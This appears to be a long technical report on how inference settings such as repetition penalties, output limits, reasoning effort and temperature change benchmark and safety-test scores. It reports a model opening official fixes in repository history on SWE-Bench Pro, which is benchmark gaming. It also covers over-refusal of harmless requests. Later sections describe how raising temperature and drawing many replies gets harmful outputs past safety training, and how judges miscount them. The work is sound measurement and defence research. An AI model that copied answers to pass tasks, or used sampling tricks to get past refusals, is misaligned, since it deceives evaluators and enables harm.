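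On GSM8K, turning off prefix caching changed Ollama's scores by about a point at most. The penalty's 11.67-point effect is much larger than that, but its 1.67-point effect is only slightly larger. On GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, the penalty changed the number of correct answers by three or four, while turning off prefix caching changed the distilled model's total by seven. The evidence that the default penalty lowers scores is therefore strong only for one model on one mathematics test.

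For Llama, the penalty and start-token corrections add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the 9.9-point gap between Ollama and Transformers on GSM8K. For the distilled model, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap of 16.6, so the two corrections probably fix some of the same answers.

The gap between the engines' scores stayed about the same when Pape and colleagues sampled at T = 0.7, so it is not limited to greedy decoding. They tested Ollama 0.13.5, which still applied the older default penalty of 1.1. Users can override this default by setting the penalty to 1.0 in the request.

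### Why a penalty hurts step-by-step mathematics

A worked solution has to repeat numbers, operators and the names of quantities from line to line. Suppose the next correct token is a 6, which the solution has already used, with a logit of 20. The runner-up is an 8, which has not appeared, with a logit of 18.5. Without a penalty, the 6 is about 4.5 times as likely as the 8. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the 6's logit to 18.2, so greedy decoding writes the 8 and every later line builds on the wrong digit. At a logit of 20, this penalty overturns any lead smaller than about 1.8, which corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1.

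The penalty does its damage when the choice is between a used token and an unused one. If both tokens have already appeared and both have positive logits, the penalty divides both by 1.1 and their order stays the same. *LZ Penalty* (2025) points out that the penalty ignores how often a token has appeared, so it treats a space or a full stop like any other repeated token. If the value is too high, the engine can no longer use such tokens where the text needs them.

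If this account is right, longer solutions should suffer more because they offer more chances for a wrong choice. That fits the gap between the distilled reasoning model and Llama, but Qwen3 4B's overall score did not fall, though some of its individual answers changed. One possible reason is that, as Hollows demonstrated, the same penalty has a different strength on models whose logits are at different levels.

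Penalties that target longer repeats can also lower accuracy. One called DRY makes a token less likely if it would extend a copy of an earlier passage, starting with a match of three tokens. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) tested DRY on GSM8K and MATH-500 with up to 8,192 tokens per reply, and accuracy fell by 2.5 to 14.2 points compared with the default sampler. On MATH-500, a Qwen model failed 85 problems with DRY that it had solved with the default sampler, and 58 of those replies hit the token limit. The penalty can therefore lengthen a solution as well as introduce errors, perhaps because the model keeps trying other ways to write an expression it needs.

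The same paper cites an earlier test in which DRY made almost no difference. Llama-3-70B scored 92.1 percent on GSM8K without it and 92.0 percent with it, but the penalty in that test covered only the last 1,024 tokens. Either the shorter range or the larger model could explain the result.

Penalties are meant to stop loops, and the distilled DeepSeek model often loops under greedy decoding. On GPQA-Diamond, its replies were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on Transformers. Ollama's penalty may have ended many loops, but the model still scored lower there, at 27.3 percent against 33.3 percent on Transformers.

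### How a short limit lowers a score

Take a test of 200 questions on which a model finishes 85 percent of its replies within the output-token limit and gets 90 percent of the finished ones right. If the scoring program counts every cut-off reply as wrong, the score is:

0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, or 76.5 percent

The model finished 170 replies, and 153 of them were right. The 30 unfinished replies don't show whether it could have solved those questions. With a higher limit, the score could be anywhere from 76.5 percent, if all 30 were wrong, to 91.5 percent, if all were right. The 90 percent accuracy on finished replies is not a good forecast, because a model usually writes its longest replies to the hardest questions. If half of the 30 were right, the score would be 84 percent.

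A short output limit can reverse a ranking. A second model that finishes every reply and gets 80 percent right is ahead at the short limit but would be behind at the longer one. An evaluator can detect cut-off replies by counting those that ended at the limit, since API responses usually include the reason a reply stopped.

According to Kimi's *Best Practices for Benchmarking*, Kimi K2.6 limits output to 32,768 tokens when a request leaves out max_tokens, and thinking is on by default. The same page recommends 96k tokens for AIME 2026, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, while a general note at the top recommends 128k for reasoning benchmarks and 256k for coding benchmarks. Because LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, two evaluators could both follow Kimi's advice and set limits for it that differ by a factor of almost three.

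In its own test on AIME 2025, Kimi set the output limit to 98,304 tokens, three times the default of 32,768. The model averaged 98.4 percent over 32 runs, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Someone who copies the temperature of 1.0 and the top-p of 0.95 but leaves out the limit would get the default, which may lower the score. The size of the drop depends on how many replies need more than 32,768 tokens. The 32 runs of 30 problems produce 960 replies, so every ten that are cut off lower the average by up to about one point.

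Raising the output limit does not always help. Most of the cut-off replies that Twist and colleagues examined were in a loop, so a higher limit would mostly have produced more repetition.

### A dispute over a token limit

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty can be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

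Shojaee and colleagues at Apple let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models use up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 replies per model for each puzzle size. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves. They wrote fewer thinking tokens as they neared the point of collapse, mostly while well below their token limits. The researchers concluded that current reasoning models may be running into fundamental barriers.

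Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had measured limits on output. His first version assumed that a model has to write out the full move list again at every step. On that assumption, 64,000 tokens run out at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. Commenters pointed out that the models actually write the list once, at the end, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about ten tokens per move, the final list needs:

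tokens ≈ 10 × (2^N − 1), plus a little for formatting

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the move list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The limit makes 13 disks impossible, and 12 disks fit only if the model spends less than about 23,000 tokens on thinking. The limit cannot explain failures at eight or ten disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and argues that models choose to stop early. His evidence is a replication, posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. He also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy firmly.

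Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but Shojaee and colleagues were also testing whether it can carry the method out. When they put the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with 10, and a token limit can't easily explain an error that early.

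Length can still cause failures when there is no output limit. A model with a one in ten thousand chance of error at each token would write a fully correct list for ten disks only 36 percent of the time.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, it has no solution for six or more pairs, so every model scores zero on those cases regardless of its ability.

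The later paper *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi. It reported no cut-off replies and concluded that the token allowance was not the main constraint. For this puzzle, then, the limit determines the result from 13 disks upwards but has little to do with the failures that started the argument.

### Scores at each effort level

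*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several effort levels, with ten attempts per problem on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 and four per question on GPQA-Diamond. Prompts and questions stayed the same, sampling settings were the provider's defaults, and replies had a high limit of 128,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy for four of the models, in percent. The highest level tested was xhigh for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, and max for Kimi K3.

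| Model | Test | Off | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPQA | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPQA | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | AIME | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPQA | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
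| Kimi K3 | AIME | – | 65.7 | – | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| Kimi K3 | GPQA | – | 84.2 | – | 91.5 | 94.3 |

The largest jump in scores usually comes from turning reasoning on at all. GPT-5.6 Terra, which is not in the table, went from 7.3 percent on AIME with reasoning off to 89.7 percent at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5, however, scored lower on both tests at low effort than with thinking off, though the intervals overlap widely, so the order could be chance. With thinking off, it can still write its working into the visible reply.

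Models that score lower at low effort gain more from higher effort. Between low and the highest level, Luna gained 21 points on AIME and Sol gained 3. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found the same pattern on choosing the right meaning of a word in context. More effort raised GPT-5 Nano from 77.0 to 84.3 percent and GPT-5.5 only from 95.0 to 95.6, while Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1 to 92.9.

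The highest reasoning effort settings often add little to scores. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), going from high to xhigh raised GPT-5.5's score on GPQA-Diamond by 0.3 points. Going from medium to xhigh raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.3 points on AIME 2025 and lowered it by 0.5 on LiveCodeBench. Changes this small are within the run-to-run variation of tests of this size.

Small gains can still decide a ranking. On GPQA-Diamond, Sol led Kimi K3 by 7 points when both ran at low effort, but Kimi K3 at max effort led Sol at medium by almost 4. A leaderboard that accepts whichever level each team used can therefore put either model first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* checked its ranking by comparing the top three models at high effort, the highest level all three offer, and found the same order.

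Higher reasoning effort helped gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, mainly on hard questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, the 20-billion-parameter version solved 82.5 percent of 160 puzzles at low effort and 86.3 percent at high. On the 52 puzzles that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8 to 69.2 percent, while the easiest third showed no significant gain. A benchmark made mostly of easy questions would therefore show little effect from the setting. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, also reported better results for both gpt-oss models at high effort than at medium.

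### Effort in tasks with many steps

Sun and colleagues also ran agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps and uses tools. These results were less orderly. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed.

Each task ran only once per level, and a model equally good at both levels would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. When Sun and colleagues ran four attempts per task on another coding benchmark, such reversals appeared at about the rate expected by chance. The data show that a single run at a higher level can fail where a lower level succeeded, but not that xhigh hurts performance.

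On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software projects, effort raised the score for a reason that has little to do with reasoning. The project files included their own history, and the official fix was sometimes in it. Sol opened the fix in 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and in 75.0 percent at xhigh. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on 44 tasks | Low | Xhigh |
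|---|---|---|
| Original files | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| History removed, internet restricted | 59.1% | 59.1% |

The 16-point gain disappeared. A modest real gain is still possible, since there were only 44 tasks, but most of the original gain came from looking up the answers.

Higher effort also costs more on tasks that the model can solve at low effort. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, because the model reasoned more and made almost twice as many calls. Turning reasoning off can also cost more. On one set of tasks that Luna solved at every level, it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

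Sun and colleagues also tried starting every task at the lowest level and repeating it at the highest only if an outside check found that it had failed. Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 88.6 percent, compared with 83.0 at a fixed xhigh, and the cost fell by 17 percent. Because the model gets a second attempt at every task it fails, the result is closer to a best-of-two score than to a single-attempt one.

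### The same name for different amounts of reasoning

Developers build effort levels in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, gpt-oss learned to follow a keyword in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget on each problem. None of these methods ensures that a model does better on a given question at a higher effort level.

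*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that get in each other's way while using a computer, counted the reasoning tokens per task at three levels:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,945 | 8,800 | 8,826 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,079 | 2,578 | 4,237 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 301 | 760 | 1,354 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 289 | 632 | 1,994 |

At low effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote almost three times as many reasoning tokens as Sol did at high effort. It wrote practically the same number at medium and high, so a chart of its score against effort would show two points for nearly the same amount of reasoning. Companies also count and split tokens differently, which makes comparisons between developers rougher than comparisons within one model family.

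The gap is just as wide at the highest effort settings. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests words such as "this" and "there", whose meaning depends on the situation. GPT-5.2 used an average of 7,611 reasoning tokens per trial at xhigh, compared with 1,076 for Claude Opus 4.6 at max.

### When a request leaves effort out

The default effort for gpt-oss is medium, according to *Medmarks*, which is lower than the defaults of DeepSeek's API and Kimi K3.

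Sun and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.7 percent on AIME at high effort, the default on Anthropic's API, and 79.7 percent with reasoning off, the default through OpenRouter. On GPQA-Diamond the gap was 7 points. Two teams that left reasoning unset could therefore publish scores this far apart if one used Anthropic's API and the other used OpenRouter.

A provider can also change what an effort level means. DeepSeek used to run V4 Pro at high effort even when the user selected low, then stopped doing so. For the related model V4 Flash, Sun and colleagues measured 64.0 percent on Terminal-Bench at high effort and 56.2 percent at low. That gap is seven of 89 tasks in single runs, so its size is uncertain. If V4 Pro behaves similarly, a team that repeated a low-effort test after the change would see a lower score and might blame the model.

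### High effort with a low limit

A tight output limit can make higher effort look harmful. In this example with made-up numbers, high effort makes finished replies more accurate. For simplicity, that accuracy is the same at both limits:

| Effort | Accuracy of finished replies | Finished within 32,768 tokens | Score | Finished within 98,304 tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 99% | 79.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
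| High | 92% | 80% | 73.6% | 98% | 90.2% |

High reasoning effort seems to lower the score by almost 6 points at the shorter output limit and raises it by 10 points at the longer one. A researcher who saw only the first result might write that the model "overthinks", but the shorter limit had cut off one reply in five.

Cost and time limits can also lower a model's score at higher reasoning effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues followed the benchmark's rule that a run costing more than $5 counts as a failure even if the repair is correct. Tasks that Sol solved at every effort level cost on average about 4.5 times as much at xhigh as at low. At that ratio, a repair that costs $1.50 at low effort would cost about $6.80 at xhigh and score zero. Terminal-Bench stops each task after a set time, so a model that reasons longer has less time for the rest of the task.

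Giving every model the same output limit can also make a test unfair. In the test of "this" and "there", a limit of 5,000 tokens would have been more than enough for Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort but would have cut off a typical GPT-5.2 reply at xhigh.

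## How settings change refusal and attack success rates

In safety tests, a model receives requests it should decline. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful reply. Some tests use plain requests, while others alter them to get past the model's safety training, which is called jailbreaking. A judge, usually another language model, reads and labels each reply.

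Sampling settings can change refusal and attack success rates by changing what the model writes or by making its replies harder for the judge to read. The rates also depend on how many replies the tester draws. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) that varying the decoding settings alone raised the rate of harmful replies from safety-trained open models.

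### One reply or any of many

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined that result. Huang and colleagues had drawn 392 replies to each prompt, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the reply that looked most harmful, and a judge decided whether that reply was harmful. By this count, 89 percent of the prompts succeeded against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The method Huang and colleagues compared theirs with reached 31 percent, but it was tested with only one reply per prompt.

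If each reply has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply among K is 1 − (1 − p)^K, the formula used earlier for pass@K. With a chance of 2 percent per reply and 50 replies:

1 − 0.98^50 = 1 − 0.364 = 0.636, or 64 percent

| Chance per reply | Any of 10 replies | Any of 50 replies | Any of 392 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
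| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that replies harmfully once in a hundred attempts would therefore count as broken on almost every prompt under the 392-reply rule. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing 89 with 31 percent to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

A repeat of the experiment used 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 replies per prompt at every setting, to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the number of replies. It also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the share of harmful replies stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, it rose more clearly with temperature. The share of prompts with at least one harmful reply among the 49 did rise for the 13B model as temperature,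 top-k and top-p increased.

The average can stay flat while this second rate climbs because temperature spreads the risk over more prompts. Take 100 prompts, of which 20 always get a harmful reply under greedy decoding and 80 never do. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the chance to 92 percent on the first group and raises it to 2 percent on the second. The average per reply is unchanged:

0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.20

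With 50 replies per prompt, nearly all of the first group and 64 percent of the second produce at least one harmful reply, so the attack success rate rises from 20 to 71 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues measured a similar shift. At higher temperatures, the chance of a harmful reply fell on many prompts, while more prompts went from almost no chance to a slight one.

They found the same pattern on another set of 160 prompts. Its creators had reported an attack success rate of 31 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat with one reply per prompt and no jailbreak. The rate was 83 percent when an attack counted as successful if any of 50 replies at T = 2.0 was harmful. The two figures come from different judges, and the paper's main text gives the 83 percent for the 7B model while its appendix names the 13B. Many of the prompts were not harmful. Some asked for tips on using dating apps, and answering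 only one of the ten political prompts would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules.

The rate per reply describes what someone who asks once will get, and it is the better measure for comparing settings. The any-of-many rate measures the risk from a person who keeps asking, but it means little unless the tester also states the number of replies.

### What a higher temperature does to refusals

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts from the JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak benchmarks. The models should refuse 1,300 of these prompts and answer the other 1,350. Howard and colleagues recorded each model's greedy reply, then drew ten replies at each of the temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Replies could be up to 128 tokens long, and reasoning was off. Three safety models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

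Refusals are sensitive to temperature because the first few words of a reply often determine whether it is a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.98 at T = 1 and one alternative has the remaining 0.02. Raising the temperature to T = 2 reduces the odds of refusal from 49:1 to 7:1, so the alternative appears in one reply in eight.

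The filters can also matter. In this example, an engine that applies a top-p of 0.95 before temperature removes the alternative, while one that applies temperature first keeps it. A reply can open differently without changing whether the model refuses. At T = 2.0, 43 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to those requests diverged from the greedy wording within four tokens, but the model kept 93 percent of its JailbreakBench refusals.

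The table gives results at T = 2.0. The first three columns cover WildJailbreak, the largest of the three benchmarks, and the last covers all three. "Greedy refusals kept" is the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that the model still refused when sampling.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, greedy | Harmful requests refused, T = 2.0 | Greedy refusals kept | At least one non-refusal in ten replies |
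|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | 90.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | 84.0% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 94.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | 92.1% | 15.6% |

The third column makes temperature look more damaging than the first two do because it covers only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. Sampling can only lower that column from 100 percent, and the column leaves out greedy answers that sampling turns into refusals. On average across the seven models, the share of greedy refusals kept was 9.4 points below 100 percent, but the share of harmful requests refused fell by only 3.7 points, from 81.2 to 77.5 percent. Garbled replies, which count as failures, account for part of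 that 3.7-point drop.

At T = 1.0, within the range that developers commonly recommend, the models kept 94.0 to 98.5 percent of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding on WildJailbreak. A reply can be harmless without being a refusal. For prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, 0.7 to 1.4 percent of the replies at T = 2.0 were harmful.

The last column shows why an average is not enough to calculate the any-of-many rate. On harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, 6.2 percent of its replies at T = 2.0 were readable non-refusals. If every request had had the same chance per reply, 47 percent of them would have produced at least one non-refusal in ten replies. The measured share, on nearly the same set of requests, was 25 percent because the non-refusals cluster on certain requests. The formula therefore needs each request's own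 rate.

### Small changes between 0 and 1

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, tested nine open models on 989 prompts about fraud, market manipulation and other financial misconduct. A system prompt encouraged the models to comply. Three judge models labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure, and a prompt counted as a success if at least two of them chose the last. These are the attack success rates:

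| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | Change from 0 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| domyn-small-9B | 87.9% | 88.3% | 88.7% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 88.7% | 89.1% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 85.5% | 84.2% | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.4% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% | +2.7 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | 92.2% | 94.2% | +2.5 |
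| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 53.6% | 53.9% | +0.6 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1% | 84.1% | 82.5% | +3.4 |

Dimino and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature raises attack success in most models. Eight of the nine rates rose, which supports this conclusion. If temperature had no effect, eight or more would rise only about 2 percent of the time. That figure assumes the models vary independently, but five of them come from the Qwen family and may behave alike.

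The effect of temperature is small. For a rate of 87 percent on 989 prompts, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so a difference between two runs must be about 3 points to be significant. The threshold is lower for rates closer to 100 percent. It is about 2.3 points for Olmo-3-32B-Think, so that model's 2.5-point rise from T = 0 to T = 1.0 is barely significant. The other eight changes over that range are not significant, although Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's 5-point rise from T = 0 to T = 0.5 is. Because the same prompts were used at each temperature, the true thresholds should be somewhat lower. Seven of the models complied with at least 79 percent of the prompts at T = 0, which left little room for an increase.

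The number of attempts mattered far more than temperature. Letting a conversation run for up to five turns, with the temperature at 0 throughout, raised the rate for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B from 53.3 to 95.9 percent.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a jailbreak that works 10 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 40 percent of the time at temperature 1. In the paper's experiments, raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed attack success by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction.

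Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers need not report the target model's temperature, but they used only ten prompts, which is too few to support that advice. In a single run, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 percentage points, so an effect as small as those in the financial test could not be detected.

### When a broken reply counts as a refusal

A garbled reply neither refuses a request nor fulfils it, but many scoring schemes have no category for it. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests at a moderate temperature and gives harmful replies to the other 20. At a high temperature, half of its replies turn to noise, and the rest divide in the same proportions as before:

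| | Moderate temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 80 | 40 |
| Harmful | 20 | 10 |
| Garbled | 0 | 50 |
| Attack success if garbled replies count as refusals | 20% | 10% |
| Attack success if garbled replies count as harmful | 20% | 60% |
| Attack success among readable replies | 20% | 20% |

The same model looks twice as safe, three times as dangerous or unchanged, depending on the judge. The last row can also be wrong, since some requests may produce noise more often than others.

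In a pilot by Howard and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B ran with its developer's default top-p of 0.9, and a detector flagged 70.5 percent of its replies as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97 percent at T = 2.0. La Rosa found a similar collapse in the same model on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A refusal rate for those replies would mostly measure how the judge treats nonsense. Howard and colleagues therefore switched that model to a different token filter and counted degenerate replies separately for all seven models.

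Judges can undercount or overcount successful attacks. In the financial test, the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B fell as the temperature rose. Dimino and colleagues suggest that its replies became less coherent and so looked more like refusals or safe alternatives. Huang and colleagues' judge labelled replies as harmful when they contained only a marker for unknown text or for the end of the reply, so the researchers filtered those replies out.

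Looping and short output limits can have the same effect at ordinary temperatures. A judge that finds nothing harmful in a looping reply may record a refusal. If a limit cuts off a reply after a harmless introduction, the harmful part never appears. A short limit can also hide a refusal when a model opens by offering help and declines a sentence later. Howard and colleagues found only 31 such replies among 8,512 greedy refusals. The refusal typically began 22 tokens in, and in all but one reply it began within the first 64. Their limit of 128 tokens caught nearly all of these refusals, but a limit of 20 would have cut off about half.

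The length of a reply can also affect the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, in which attack success fell as replies grew longer in tokens. Extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful reply harmless, so they suspect that the judge made different errors on long replies than on short ones. Two teams with different output limits could then report different attack success rates for the same model, even if it complied equally often in both tests.

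### Errors that depend on the wording

Some judges detect refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Howard and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B's replies to harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding. At T = 1.0, 72.5 percent of the replies opened with a known refusal phrase, compared with 47.3 percent at T = 2.0. The three-model panel, which judged the whole reply, classed 95.6 and 92.5 percent as refusals. A phrase-matching judge would therefore have reported a 25-point drop in refusals, compared with the panel's 3-point drop.

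A language model acting as judge can have a milder version of the same problem. If α is the true attack success rate, the rate a judge reports is, on average:

reported rate = (share of harmful replies it catches) × α + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose half of the replies in each of two tests are harmful. In the first test, the judge catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless ones, so it reports an attack success rate of 60 percent. In the second, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent, so it reports 46 percent. The judge is right about 80 percent of the replies in both tests. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to compare two models, but the same problem can arise with one model at two temperatures, because temperature changes the model's wording, which can change the judge's error rates. Checking a judge's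 accuracy at one temperature therefore doesn't show that it can reliably compare attack success rates across temperatures.

Human readers agreed with Howard and colleagues' panel on 45 of 50 replies. In all five disagreements, the panel recorded a refusal and most of the readers did not, so the panel may somewhat overstate refusal rates. The check left out garbled replies.

### The judge's settings and the engine

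When a language model judges whether a jailbreak succeeded, its own temperature can change the measured success rate. Monteuuis and colleagues tested this with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge called it harmful a set number of times in a row. With the judge at temperature 0, ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one, because all ten were identical. At 1.0, the rates changed by 15 to 54 points. The largest change, from 86 to 32 percent, came when they required ten harmful verdicts.

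The paper's introduction describes a higher judge temperature as inflating attack success by up to 54 points, but its results section reports a drop of that size. A drop is expected under the ten-verdict rule, because a judge that calls a borderline reply harmful 90 percent of the time does so ten times in a row in only 35 percent of cases. With a single verdict, chance can push the rate up or down. In the paper's example, a judge sees seven clearly harmful replies and three that it labels harmful half the time, so a single pass can give a rate anywhere from 70 to 100 percent.

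The inference engine also affects these scores. In the comparison by Pape and colleagues described in the previous section, JailbreakBench results differed by 8.9 points between engines, or about nine of the benchmark's 100 harmful requests. That gap is larger than any change between T = 0 and T = 1.0 in the financial test. The gap alone does not show which difference between the engines caused it.

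### A proposed remedy

Howard and colleagues propose a method to keep a model's refusals intact at high temperatures. Before it samples, the engine decodes a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of the model's refusal openings. If the text stops matching within the first three tokens, the engine discards it and samples a reply at the requested temperature. If it still matches, the engine continues decoding greedily and the user receives the resulting refusal.

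At T = 2.0, the method raised the average share of greedy refusals kept from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. It also reduced the share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten replies, from 14.5–38.2 percent to 1.5–11.9 percent, depending on the model. Part of this drop comes from returning the same greedy refusal ten times. The extra check added only 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the typical waiting time for requests that the model did not refuse, because the engine reuses its calculations for the prompt.

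The remedy preserves only the decisions the model makes under greedy decoding (temperature 0). It does not help with harmful requests that the model already answers at that setting, and it also preserves refusals of harmless requests. At T = 2.0, Gemma 4 E4B answered 76.6 percent of JailbreakBench's harmless requests with ordinary sampling and 68.5 percent with the remedy.

The method would also add a hidden variable if a provider adopted it without announcing it. A tester who requested T = 2.0 would receive greedy replies to some prompts and sampled replies to others, so the measured refusal rate would depend on the provider's software as well as the model.

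### Harmless requests

A model can also fail by refusing too much. Howard and colleagues' prompts include 1,350 that a model should answer: 100 from JailbreakBench, 250 from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, and 1,000 from WildJailbreak. The table gives the share answered under greedy decoding, followed by the share at T = 2.0:

| Model | JailbreakBench | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
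| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0% → 88.5% | 94.0% → 94.2% | 94.0% → 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.0% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 90.4% | 90.8% → 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.0% → 70.0% | 94.4% → 82.8% | 91.9% → 84.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73.0% → 72.9% | 78.4% → 79.3% | 85.3% → 85.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.0% → 76.6% | 85.2% → 85.8% | 88.3% → 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87.0% → 86.9% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% → 88.1% | 92.0% → 88.5% | 94.2% → 93.0% |

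The share of requests answered rose in 11 of the 21 cases and fell in 10, so temperature had no consistent effect. Most of the changes were small, except that Qwen3.8-27B answered 11.6 points fewer XSTest requests. Degenerate replies count as unanswered here, but they made up at most 7.2 percent of replies in any of these results, so at least 4 points of the fall must be additional refusals. High temperature weakened this model's refusals of harmful requests and added refusals of harmless ones, which looks more like noise in its decisions than a shift towards compliance.

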